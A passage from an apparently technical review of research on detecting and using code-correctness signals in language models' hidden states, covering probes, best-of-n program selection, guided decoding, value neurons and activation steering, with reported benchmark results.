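Ribeiro and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in accuracy came from each source. On BigCodeBench, the training pairs accounted for 75%, the recipe (method, token position and prompts) for 16% and the model for 9%. On HumanEval, the shares were 18%, 42% and 40%. The direction therefore depends heavily on the training pairs, as one would expect if it mixed correctness with whatever else distinguished those pairs.

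With one recipe, directions fitted to the generated tasks scored only about 13% on BigCodeBench for three of the four models, where chance is 25%. To score that far below chance, a direction must consistently rank wrong programs above correct ones, so it was detecting something that goes with correct code in one dataset and with incorrect code in the other.

### Planting the bug

One remedy is to train on pairs that differ only in the bug. Ribeiro and colleagues applied 20 kinds of small automatic edits, called mutations, to each benchmark's reference solutions. These included replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, deleting a statement, and returning `None` instead of a value. They kept the mutants that failed the tests, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

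Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to keep the direction from depending on surface features. They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrite the mutants with different names and structure, and kept each rewrite that still failed in the same way. The table shows how often mean-difference directions picked the correct program out of four, averaged over models, prompts and token positions.

| Programs used to fit the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
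|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark: reference solutions and failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Another benchmark (MBPP+) | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Tasks and programs generated by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Same benchmark: reference solutions and mutants | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| The same, with rewritten mutants added | 19.0% | 48.5% |

The mutation pairs did not help on either benchmark, and on BigCodeBench they did worse than guessing. However, the direction separated held-out mutation pairs with 83.3% accuracy for BigCodeBench and 71.6% for HumanEval.

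Part of the failure on BigCodeBench comes from the choice of layer. The layer that best separates a program from its mutants is not the one that best ranks independent attempts. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. The best layer, picked in hindsight, reached 36.8%, far below the 61.6% for ordinary pairs.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy of it is a different skill from judging an independent attempt, which may use another algorithm. The mutations used to damage the programs may also differ from the mistakes models make.

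Another possible explanation is that the direction tracks whether a program was edited, since the correct program in each pair was always the unedited original. A condition changed to `if True:` looks odd whether or not it breaks the program. One can control for this by comparing edited programs that still pass with edited programs that fail.

Miglani and colleagues paired passing and failing mutants by type of edit, and their probe for DiffuCoder had an AUC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. Both scores are above chance, so the probe probably responds to the bug itself to some extent. They are also well below 83.3%, as one would expect if tampering explained part of that higher figure, although the models and benchmarks differ.

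The table also gives a rough check on how much of the 56.7% came from differences in authorship. In the generated tasks, a language model wrote both programs in each pair, and in the plain mutation pairs, both programs come from the reference solution. Directions learned from these sets therefore can't separate programs by author, and both score below chance on BigCodeBench. This suggests that authorship accounted for much of the 56.7%.

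Two results count against the authorship explanation. On HumanEval, the same two kinds of training data gave 42.6% and 47.6%, well above chance. On BigCodeBench, adding the rewritten mutants did not improve the score, even though they bring back the authorship clue because the larger model rewrote only incorrect programs. The rewrites may keep too much of the original programs for this second result to be decisive. A cleaner test would repeat the experiment with correct and incorrect candidates from the same model.

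### Information that the model cannot use

Even if a probe detects correctness, it is an outside classifier, and its success does not show that the model's later layers can use the same information. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *From Brewing into Resolution*, using models that predict a program's output, which is a different task from writing code. The programs are short pieces of Python whose answer is a single digit. For example, one starts with a = 3 and b = 4, replaces (a, b) with (b, a + 1) four times, and ends with a = 5.

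At every layer, Chen and colleagues applied two tests to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The first was a linear probe for the correct digit. For the second, they copied the state into a new run of the model whose prompt left out the program and kept only the closing words, such as "The value of result is". The remaining layers had to produce the digit from the copied state alone. They then subtracted the scores that this bare prompt produced without the copied state, to correct for any digit it favoured.

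In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first found the right digit an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth, before both tests succeeded at the same layer. Across 16 models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. Lucky early guesses by the probe could exaggerate the gap, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required success in two or three layers in a row.

Some runs failed because the answer never reached a usable form, and others because later layers lost it. On arithmetic programs, 35.6% of runs passed both tests at some layer but still ended with the wrong digit. On programs with nested function calls, the more common problem was that runs never passed both tests at the same layer. The second test is imperfect, though, since 17.7% of the runs that never did so still produced the right digit, compared with 10% for guessing.

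Chen and colleagues then tried to restore the lost answer by copying the usable state into a later layer, which corrected 47.8% of the runs that had lost it. In runs where the answer never became usable and no other digit took over, copying the state from the layer where the probe first succeeded into the last few layers corrected 22–38%. Choosing which state to copy requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so these results show what the model can use rather than how to repair an unknown error. The problem could well be worse for code, because knowing that a program is wrong does not specify a fix in the way that a digit specifies the answer.

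Campos and colleagues tried to restrict a probe to information the model uses. They asked the model whether a program was correct and searched for a small part of the hidden state that controlled its "Yes" or "No". Copying the right part from one program's run into another's would carry the verdict across. They then trained a probe on that part alone to predict whether the verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B and an unfamiliar programming language, this probe beat the best conventional signal by 0.04 AUC on average. The advantage did not hold consistently for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, or when the benchmark changed. The method also isolates the model's opinion of a program, which can be wrong.

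## Can it pick the right program from several candidates?

Internal error signals can sometimes help pick the right program, but the gains so far are small. Outside software reads the signal as a score and makes the choice, so the model does not need to use the information in its own activations. However, the score must differ between programs for the same task, and this is the weaker part of the signal. In the main study on code, the program ranked first out of ten was correct about as often as a single ordinary attempt.

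### The procedure and its cost

For best-of-n selection with a correctness direction, the model writes n programs with enough randomness that they differ. The software then feeds each program through the model once more, together with the task description, and keeps the one whose last-token hidden state scores highest along the direction.

The extra pass may be unnecessary. Campos and colleagues compared a probe on a separate judging prompt with one that read the states the model had already computed while writing the code. For programs for the same problem in the training language, the probe on the code-writing states had an AUC of 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.55 for the probe on the judging prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the two were almost equal (0.78 and 0.77).

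Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues compared the computing time their direction needs with that of RankEF, a separate model trained on test results to rank programs without running them. Setting up RankEF took 72 GPU-hours to generate sample programs, 10 CPU-hours to test them and 90 GPU-hours to train the model. Fitting a direction took an average of 3.75 seconds once the labelled pairs were ready. Ranking takes 0.40 seconds per task with the direction and 0.20 with RankEF, but RankEF would have to rank programs for about 3 million tasks before its faster ranking offset its longer setup.

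Compared with running tests, a score saves little when quick tests already exist, as they often do for short functions.

### Choosing one program from four

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues released their study in 2025 and presented it at ICSE, a software-engineering conference, in April 2026. They used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama. In the first experiment, each model had to identify the one correct program among four, so random guessing would score 25%.

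Each task had four candidate programs. The correct one was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the other three were failed attempts by other language models. The dataset had 151 tasks from HumanEval and 457 from BigCodeBench. The researchers fitted the direction on a tenth of the tasks, chose the layer on another tenth and tested on the rest.

Summing the odd numbers at even positions shows how token likelihood can favor a wrong program. For the list [3, 4, 5, 7], positions 0 and 2 hold 3 and 5, so the answer is 8. The wrong program loops over `range(1, len(lst), 2)`, which visits positions 1 and 3, and returns 7. The rest of its code is ordinary, while the correct program is a dense one-liner that checks `idx%2==0 and x%2==1`.

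Likelihood is averaged over all tokens, so a single bad token has little effect. Suppose the wrong program has 50 tokens, of which 49 have a probability of 0.9 and the faulty "1" has a probability of 0.3. Its average log probability is −0.127. If the correct program's style is less common and all its tokens have a probability of 0.85, its average is −0.163, so it ranks lower. These numbers are invented, but they show how CodeLlama could have ranked the wrong program higher.

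The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models, with the direction fitted on the same benchmark.

| Method | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Token likelihood | 5–6% | 21–37% |
| Stated confidence, seven-step scale | 25–38% | 7–41% |
| Stated confidence, true or false | 24–41% | 7–27% |
| Correctness direction | 50–56% | 41–61% |

The direction scored higher than likelihood and stated confidence for every model. But likelihood's score of 5% on BigCodeBench is suspicious, because random guessing would score about 25%. Likelihood was probably higher for the three programs written by a language model than for the one written by a person. The direction may also have been sensitive to authorship, in a way that raised its score.

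Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues later reached 71–77% on BigCodeBench with a different method, but they used the same four-way test, so their result has the same weakness.

### Choosing among a model's own programs

The second experiment is closer to real use. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and each method ranked them. Because the same model wrote all ten, a method can't find the correct program by recognizing who wrote it. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct on HumanEval. It uses the direction that did best on average, which was fitted to tasks and programs generated by a language model.

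| Model | Single attempt | Random pick | Likelihood | Stated confidence (seven-step) | RankEF | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 34.7% | 38.0% | 33.9% | 26.4% | 35.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen | 85.1% | 64.5% | 80.2% | 24.8% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| CodeLlama | 41.3% | 35.5% | 39.7% | 31.4% | 34.7% | 31.4% |
| OpenCoder | 78.5% | 76.9% | 76.0% | 64.5% | 75.2% | 80.2% |
| Average | 59.9% | 53.7% | 57.5% | 36.8% | 56.6% | 59.5% |

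Choosing among ten candidates with the direction beat a random pick by 5.8 percentage points on average, but it did not beat generating a single program at low temperature, a setting that keeps the model close to its most probable tokens. The ten candidates presumably came from more random sampling, which makes them more varied but worse on average. For Qwen, choosing with the direction only brought accuracy back to that of the single attempt.

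The differences between methods are also small in absolute terms. On the 121 test tasks, Mistral made 50 correct picks and RankEF made 43. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues report that only a few comparisons were statistically significant.

Success rates on BigCodeBench were very low because the experiment used only tasks that three larger models had all failed. The direction's top pick was correct 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 5.4% for RankEF and 4.6% for a random pick. A single attempt solved 7.4% of the tasks for Qwen and 11.4% for OpenCoder, more than any ranking method achieved for either model.

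The results depended heavily on the fitting data. With a direction fitted on the benchmark MBPP+, Qwen's top pick on HumanEval was correct 28.1% of the time, less than half as often as a random pick. The direction fitted on BigCodeBench itself, which had scored 50–56% in the four-way test, averaged 3.5% here, slightly below random. This supports the suspicion that it had relied on authorship, although it trailed random picking by only about four tasks per model.

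One would expect modest gains from the same-task AUCs of 0.58–0.64 that Campos and colleagues measured. If the scores of correct and incorrect programs follow bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUC of 0.62 would pick the one correct program out of four about 37% of the time. For Qwen3-Coder, no trained method ranked programs for the same problem better than the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the code was correct.

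### What the headline gains measure

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues summarize their results with much larger numbers because they use relative gains rather than percentage points. On HumanEval, they report that the direction improved pass@1 by 21.3%, compared with 17.7% for RankEF. On BigCodeBench, the improvement was 51.1%, compared with 32.5% for random choice. By this measure, a rise from 40% to 48.5% is a 21.3% improvement.

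The figures are consistent with an average over shortlists of one to five programs, where a task counts as solved if any program on the list is correct. They cannot be gains for the top-ranked program, since the table above shows no average improvement over a single attempt.

A longer list is more likely to include a correct program, however the programs are ranked. If three of the ten programs are correct, five chosen at random will include at least one of them 92% of the time. This would explain how random choice could appear to improve pass@1 by 32.5%. Lists chosen using the direction did about 14% better than random lists (1.511 divided by 1.325), and only that gain comes from the signal. By the same calculation, the direction's advantage over RankEF on HumanEval is about 3%.

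A shortlist is useful if someone then tests the programs on it. For Mistral on HumanEval, the five programs ranked highest by one version of the direction included a correct one for 64.5% of tasks, compared with 67.8% for all ten programs. Testing only those five would therefore have reduced the share of tasks solved by just 3.3 percentage points, though five programs chosen at random would also have included a correct one for many of the solvable tasks.

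### The ceiling on selection

A selector can only pick a correct program if the model wrote one, so its ceiling is the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, called pass@n or the oracle score. With ten candidates per task on HumanEval, this ceiling was 67.8% for Mistral and 95.9% for Qwen. Choosing by the direction achieved about 11% of the possible improvement over a random pick for Mistral and 66% for Qwen.

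Sampling more candidates raises the best score a selector could reach, but each extra candidate adds less. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) sampled 100 candidates per problem, where each problem was to turn compiled code back into source code. The best possible score rose steeply over the first 20 or so candidates and flattened between 60 and 80. With all 100, a perfect selector would have beaten a random choice by 16–33 percentage points.

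An imperfect selector can also do worse with a larger pool, because the pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the selector overrates. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model that scores the text of an answer, to choose among a small Llama model's solutions to school maths problems. Accuracy fell from 54.8% with four candidates to 43.4% with 64.

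Their own scorer, SWIFT, did not have this problem on the same task, where its accuracy rose from 80.0% to 87.6%. SWIFT computes a reward and a weight for every token from the hidden states of all layers, then takes the weighted average. It has at most 300,000 parameters. On MATH, a harder benchmark, it averaged 57.5%, compared with 52.9% for the best of the text-based models. SWIFT had the advantage of training on each benchmark's own problems, but a text-based model fine-tuned on the same data reached only 51.1%. (A probe for arithmetic, covered later under training rewards, also worked as a selector.)

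The training objective may be part of the reason why selection works better in some studies than in others. An ordinary probe learns from programs for many tasks at once, so it can lower its training error by detecting which tasks are hard. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, avoided this on maths problems by comparing only answers to the same problem. For a correct answer with score $s_i$ and an incorrect one with score $s_j$, the loss is

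$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one scores 0, and 2.13 if the scores are reversed. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the scorer can't lower it just by recognizing that a problem is hard. With eight candidates per problem, the 2-million-parameter scorer matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text-based one in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter maths scorer was still better on the harder benchmarks. These results are for maths, and code may differ, but the same loss would work with any set of programs labelled by tests.

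### Running the candidates instead

Selecting a program with even a few trusted tests can come close to the best possible score. In *How Much Evidence Should a Coding Agent's Self-Correction Carry?* (2026), a selector chose among eight candidates using four visible test runs. It scored 71.4% on RunBugRun, a benchmark of programs to repair, where the best possible score was 75.4%. On CodeARC, where the model must infer a program from its behaviour, it scored 27.0% out of a possible 31.2%. Both gaps are about 4 points, while the direction's top pick on HumanEval was 11 points below the best possible score for Qwen and 27 for Mistral. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that running the code works better than relying on the direction.

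When there are no trusted tests, the model can write its own. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes CodeT, which runs every candidate on every generated test and groups the candidates that pass the same tests. It then picks a program from the group with the best combination of number of candidates and tests passed. MBR-Exec instead favours programs whose outputs agree with those of the other candidates, without using expected answers.

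*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) points out that generated tests help only if they are correct and the candidates produce different results on them. In the odd-numbers task, the list [2, 4] is useless as a test because both programs return 0. The programs return different results for [3, 4, 5, 7], but if the model has misread the task and expects 7, the test will favour the wrong program.

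Writing the tests also adds a lot of overhead. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allowed CodeT up to 500 tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval, and generating them was the largest part of CodeT's overhead. An internal score could help choose which candidates to run or break ties between those that pass.

Agreement between candidates can also be misleading. In one setting of *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, majority voting scored about 15% when it included programs that failed to compile, while a random choice scored about 59%.

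### Declining to choose

Best-of-n selection always returns a program, even when all n are wrong. A system can instead abstain by withholding the program or sending it for review. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives a simple rule, which is to accept the top-ranked program if its estimated uncertainty is at most a threshold $\tau$ and abstain otherwise. That study estimates uncertainty from differences between the candidates, but a low internal score could also be used to trigger abstention.

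A stricter threshold lets through fewer wrong programs but leaves more for people to review. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct, and the rule accepts 50, of which 45 are correct. The error rate among accepted programs is 10%, down from 40%, but someone has to review the other 50, including 15 that were correct. Setting this threshold for a correctness direction requires labelled examples, because the raw score can only be used to compare programs with each other.

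A probe's sensitivity to task difficulty can help predict how well a model will do on a problem overall. Campos and colleagues averaged a probe's scores over each problem's candidates to predict whether at least half of them would pass. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUC was 0.91 in the training language and 0.80 in a new one. They conclude that such signals are better suited to deciding which problems need checking than to picking a program.

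The probe transfers less well across benchmarks. When it was moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, its AUC was 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 for the model's probability of answering "Yes". That simpler score needs no labelled programs, so someone using a model on unfamiliar work might do as well with it until they have collected their own test results.

Asking the model to abstain is less reliable. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) told code models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". OpenCoder still wrote a program for the MBPP task about the difference of two squares, and it made the same mistake that AutoProbe had caught in three other models. In one of Campos and colleagues' test sets, Qwen3-Coder also overrated its BigCodeBench programs, approving 72% of them when only 40% passed.

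## Can it guide a program while it is being written?

Best-of-n selection happens only after the model has finished all its programs, and by then a bad choice on line 2 may have spoiled every one. Guided decoding uses the score earlier, to drop a bad line before the model builds on it. No study has guided the writing of whole programs with an activation probe at scale. In the closest experiment, a model wrote test cases for one simple function. Most of the other evidence comes from maths problems, where a probe has improved the search for solutions. But probes have done badly at finding the step where a solution fails, and search can do worse than plain repeated sampling when its scorer makes mistakes.

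### Choosing line by line

The standard algorithm is step-level beam search, which *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes for maths. For code, a step could be a line. The user chooses how many candidates to generate in each round (K) and how many to keep (b).

1. The model writes K versions of the first line.
2. The probe scores each version from the hidden state at its last token.
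3. The software keeps the b versions with the highest scores.
4. The model writes K/b versions of the next line for each program it kept.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the programs are finished.

Suppose the task is again to add up the odd numbers at even positions, with K = 4 and b = 2. Both surviving programs begin with `total = 0`, and the model writes four candidates for the next line. The numbers here are invented.

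| Next line | Completions that pass | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| `for i in range(0, len(lst), 2):` | 8 of 10 | 0.74 |
| `for i, x in enumerate(lst):` | 7 of 10 | 0.62 |
| `for x in lst:` | 2 of 10 | 0.41 |
| `for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):` | 0 of 10 | 0.35 |

The software keeps the first two. The third line contains no error, but it loses track of positions, so the program will fail unless the model adds a counter later. The probe therefore has to estimate the chance that this model will end up with a correct program if it continues from here. This is the value of the prefix $s$, meaning the prompt plus the unfinished program:

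$$V(s) = P(\text{finished program passes its tests} \mid s)$$

If the program has 20 lines of 10 tokens each, the model writes 800 tokens instead of 200, as many as for four independent programs. Scoring adds little computation. The probe needs the hidden state of each candidate line's last token, which takes one more forward pass per candidate, or 80 in all. The model needs about half of these passes anyway to continue the surviving programs.

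Labelling the training data takes far more compute. The usual method, shown in the second column of the table, is to complete each prefix several times and record the share of completions that pass. For 1,000 such programs with ten completions per line, the model would write 200,000 completions, or about 20 million tokens, and every completion needs a test run. The labels would still be noisy: if a prefix's true chance of passing is 0.5, an estimate from ten completions is typically off by about 0.16. Labelling every prefix with the final result of the program it came from takes less compute, but these labels, though right on average, are even noisier for any one prefix.

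Most of the code probes covered so far were not trained for this, because they read either the prompt or a finished program.

### The closest experiments on code

With a perfect scorer, checking unfinished text could greatly reduce the number of calls to the generator. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generator that picks 0 or 1 at random and must produce a string of D zeros. On average, checking only complete strings takes $2^D D$ calls, while checking after every digit takes $2D$. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

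The next experiment used a real probe, a linear one on layer 27 of CodeLlama 7B. The model had to write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. After every token, the probe estimated whether the text so far was correct. If the score fell below 0.1, the software erased the last four tokens and the model rewrote them, choosing its most probable token each time. This could happen up to four times per answer.

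When the probe triggered the rewriting, 71.4% of the 800 test cases requested were correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% without the probe and 66.3% when random scores triggered it. The gain over ordinary sampling is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Deeper networks classified prefixes slightly more accurately than the linear probe (97% against 96%), but produced a lower share of correct, distinct test cases (68–70%).

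Botta and colleagues also tested the line-by-line method, scoring several candidates for each line and keeping the best. This helped, but erasing and rewriting gave a better balance between accuracy and the amount of computation.

*MaxCode* (2026) used a language model's hidden states to guide a search for faster programs. A classifier on those states estimated which program was most worth improving next. However, it scored whole programs, so it could not guide the model as it wrote a line.

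### Neurons that predict success

The strongest result for search guided by hidden states comes from Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a small neural network to estimate the value of a prefix from one layer's hidden state, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. With fewer than 1% of the inputs left, the network predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining inputs, each a single number in the hidden state, value neurons.

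To test whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs these neurons, researchers set the top 1% in one layer to zero and gave the model problems from MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four early layers. It was 74.6% when they removed random neurons instead, and 76.4% when they removed those most useful for predicting the next token.

Removing value neurons from layer 2 also lowered accuracy on school maths from 93.0% to 52.8%, but accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little (42.6% to 46.2%, and 27.2% to 24.2%). Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward. Another possible explanation is that maths solutions are longer, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. The experiment shows that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not that the model uses them to estimate its own success. Xu and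 colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen neurons may simply have unusually large activations.

For the search, they trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph changes the value:

$$\delta_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, $\delta_t$ is 0.5. (The published formula also discounts later values, by a negligible amount.) The researchers call the neurons behind this prediction dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates and the software kept the one with the highest predicted change. All four share the same $V(s_{t-1})$, so with a perfect probe, ranking them by change would give the same order as ranking them by value. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

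| How the next paragraph was chosen | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, most probable token each time | 69.6% | 67.0% | 47.3% | 61.3% |
| At random from four | 77.3% | 74.8% | 46.3% | 66.1% |
| Average token log probability | 72.2% | 78.7% | 41.7% | 64.2% |
| Model's probability that the candidate is correct | 78.7% | 76.0% | 47.2% | 67.3% |
| Dopamine-neuron probe | 79.6% | 82.7% | 54.6% | 72.3% |

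The probe beat ordinary decoding by 11 percentage points on average, but choosing at random gained nearly 5 of those points. The remaining 6 are a fairer measure of what the signal contributes. This gain over random choice ranged from 2.3 points for Qwen 7B to 8.3 for Llama. A probe trained on MATH500 still helped on the school maths benchmark GSM8K, where it reached 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for random choice.

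The search experiments did not include code. Xu and colleagues used the code benchmark MBPP+ only to check that a few neurons could predict success before the model began its answer.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Xu and colleagues show a few examples in which a dopamine neuron's activation drops just as the model makes a logical error. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes can find such errors reliably. The tests used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on hard maths problems, not code.

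The researchers divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. For about 60% of those steps, they generated 8 or 16 completions starting from that step. Some failed solutions had a point of no return, a step at which the success rate dropped to 10% or less and never recovered. Others could still have succeeded from every step checked, and the largest group had almost no chance of success from the start.

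Detecting failure was the easier task. A probe trained on final results distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.81 for both models. But a classifier using features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77–0.78, so most of this performance did not require hidden states.

The probe was also worst at catching some of the failures that matter most to a search. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of the failed solutions with a point of no return as more likely than not to succeed, compared with 47% of those that the model could still have rescued.

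For the smaller model, Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe to find the point of no return. Its prediction was within two steps of that point in 46.3% of 2,289 new cases. A rule that used only the length of the solution scored 46.9%, because the point of no return usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs, even though it had access to the whole solution, while a probe used during guided decoding has access only to what the model has written so far.

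Estimating the value of each step did not work well either. A probe trained on the completion rates of failed solutions had a larger average error than always guessing zero.

On current evidence, these probes can detect that a maths solution will fail but can't locate the error any better than a guess based on length. The hidden states may still contain the error's location. Averaging five of the probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points in one of two training set-ups. The labels were also noisy, and a fault in the stored data meant that the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the solutions.

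### When more search does worse

An imperfect scorer can help a small search but limit a large one. Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, which writes independent solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. Their scorers were fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models that read the text of a partial solution. One kind estimated the chance of reaching the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

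On GSM8K, search with the step-judging scorer was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one finished solution, but about 5 points behind when each produced 32. On the harder MATH benchmark, search trailed by about 20 points with one scorer and nearly 30 with the other, even though it wrote eight candidate steps for every one it kept and so used far more computation per finished solution.

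For example, suppose each independent attempt at a problem succeeds 10% of the time. Suppose also that a search has five rounds, and that in each round the scorer has a 90% chance of keeping at least one path that can still succeed. With a single solution, search can succeed up to $0.9^5$ = 59% of the time, compared with 10% for one independent attempt. Following more paths does not raise that limit unless the scorer also becomes more reliable. Nine independent attempts would include a correct one more than 59% of the time, and 32 would include one 97% of the time.

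Keeping more paths means the scorer's mistakes do less harm, but a large gap remained even with 16 paths. Yu and colleagues found that 77–89% of the failed searches had discarded every workable path at some step. This was worse on hard problems and on those unlike the training data. When the scorer had never trained on the hardest level of MATH, search with 32 solutions fell 33 points behind repeated sampling.

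One remedy is to choose which paths to keep partly at random, so that a low score does not always eliminate a path. For the scorer that estimated the chance of success, this raised the share of rounds that kept a workable path by 2–12 percentage points.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, developed this idea further. Their method scores each proposed step for correctness and for the chance of eventual success, then accepts it with probability

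$$(\text{step score} \times \text{success score})^{\alpha}$$

For scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the chance of acceptance is 72% with $\alpha$ = 1 but about 4% with $\alpha$ = 10. If the method rejects a step, the model proposes another, up to five in total. If it rejects all five, it picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote on their answers.

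Across five benchmarks in maths, science, common sense and logic, this method averaged 63.1%, compared with 60.7% for the best form of beam search and 56.2% for a majority vote over 25 ordinary solutions. Beam search using only the step scores averaged 46.0%, slightly worse than a single attempt. On two benchmarks outside the scorer's training domain, it also became less accurate as its budget grew, though it remained competitive within that domain. These newer results confirm the weakness that Yu and colleagues found, but they also show that a less rigid search can still benefit from imperfect scores.

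The better method needed about 290 trillion operations per problem, compared with 45 trillion for the majority vote, largely because its scorer had 7 billion parameters, while the model it guided had only 1.5 billion. An activation probe could avoid most of that computation. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a scorer with about 20 million parameters that takes hidden states as input, but it helped less with common-sense questions than with maths and logic. None of these tests involved code. A majority vote on code would need a different form, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

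### Token uncertainty and early tests

There is more evidence on code for a simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about the next token. AdaDec, a method from He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDec*, uses the output probabilities and no activations. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

In 46 failed programs by DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, the median entropy was 1.26 at the token where the logic first went wrong and 0.03 elsewhere. For comparison, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 with natural logarithms, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. A typical mistake was to write `return` where the program needed a `for` loop. The right token was often the model's second or third choice.

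AdaDec pauses when the entropy exceeds a threshold learned for each model. It then looks ahead from several likely tokens and picks the one with the most promising continuation. On three code benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by up to 20.9 percentage points over always taking the most probable token, and it paused at 6.75% of tokens on average.

Of the 46 mistakes, 40 were at the start of a line, so a line-by-line search could consider alternatives at most of them. But uncertainty is an imperfect sign of error. The mistakes made up only 1.6% of the tokens in those programs, so at AdaDec's average pause rate, more than three-quarters of pauses would come at harmless tokens. Entropy is also low when the model is confidently wrong, so it can't be used to detect such mistakes.

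*Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines entropy with tests. After each line, the system checks the syntax and runs the task's public tests on the unfinished program, patched so it can run. If a check fails, the system goes back to the line named in the error message. If there is no usable line number, or the same place keeps failing, it returns to the most uncertain line instead. The table shows results for CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval.

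| Method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.23 |
| Going back, guided by uncertainty | 0.27 |
| Going back, guided by tests and error messages | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.39 |

Tests and error messages contributed more than entropy did, but entropy still raised the share of tasks solved by 0.06, or about ten of the 164 tasks. In a separate run with the same token limit, the combined system solved 41% of the tasks using an average of 644 tokens, while starting again after each failure solved 23% using 1,224, so the gain did not come from writing more code.

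Other external checks can catch errors early. *Generative Compilation* (2026) gives the model compiler errors while it is still writing a Rust file, and 55% of tasks ended in a correct program during this early phase. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) runs code as the model writes it. On three data-analysis benchmarks, errors typically appeared about 35% of the way through the program, and the share of errors fixed was 2–44 percentage points higher when repairing the partial program than when repairing the complete one.

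An activation probe would be most useful where these checks report no error, such as when an unfinished program runs normally but already follows the wrong approach. It could also replace entropy in choosing which line Wu and colleagues' system returns to. Nobody has published a comparison of the two methods, and the results on maths give little reason to expect that a probe would find the right line.

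## Does pushing activations toward "correct" repair code?

Activation steering adds a correctness direction to the model's hidden states while it writes, which changes the model's own computation, unlike selection and guided decoding. So far, steering has not repaired code reliably. In one study, it repaired about 11 Python programs and broke about 17. In another, the number of working programs stayed the same or fell slightly. Two further studies report large gains, one on Python and one on hardware designs, but it is less clear what steering made worse in those studies.

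### The "code error" feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a well-known early demonstration that Anthropic published in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's mid-sized model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a pool of a million or more.

One feature became active when a Python function used the misspelled variable name `rihgt`. It also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, to division by zero and to array overflows, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. When the researchers set the feature to three times its maximum value on bug-free code, Claude invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on the buggy code, Claude predicted the output the function would have produced without the bug. When they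 also added another Python prompt marker at the end of the text, Claude rewrote the function with the typo fixed.

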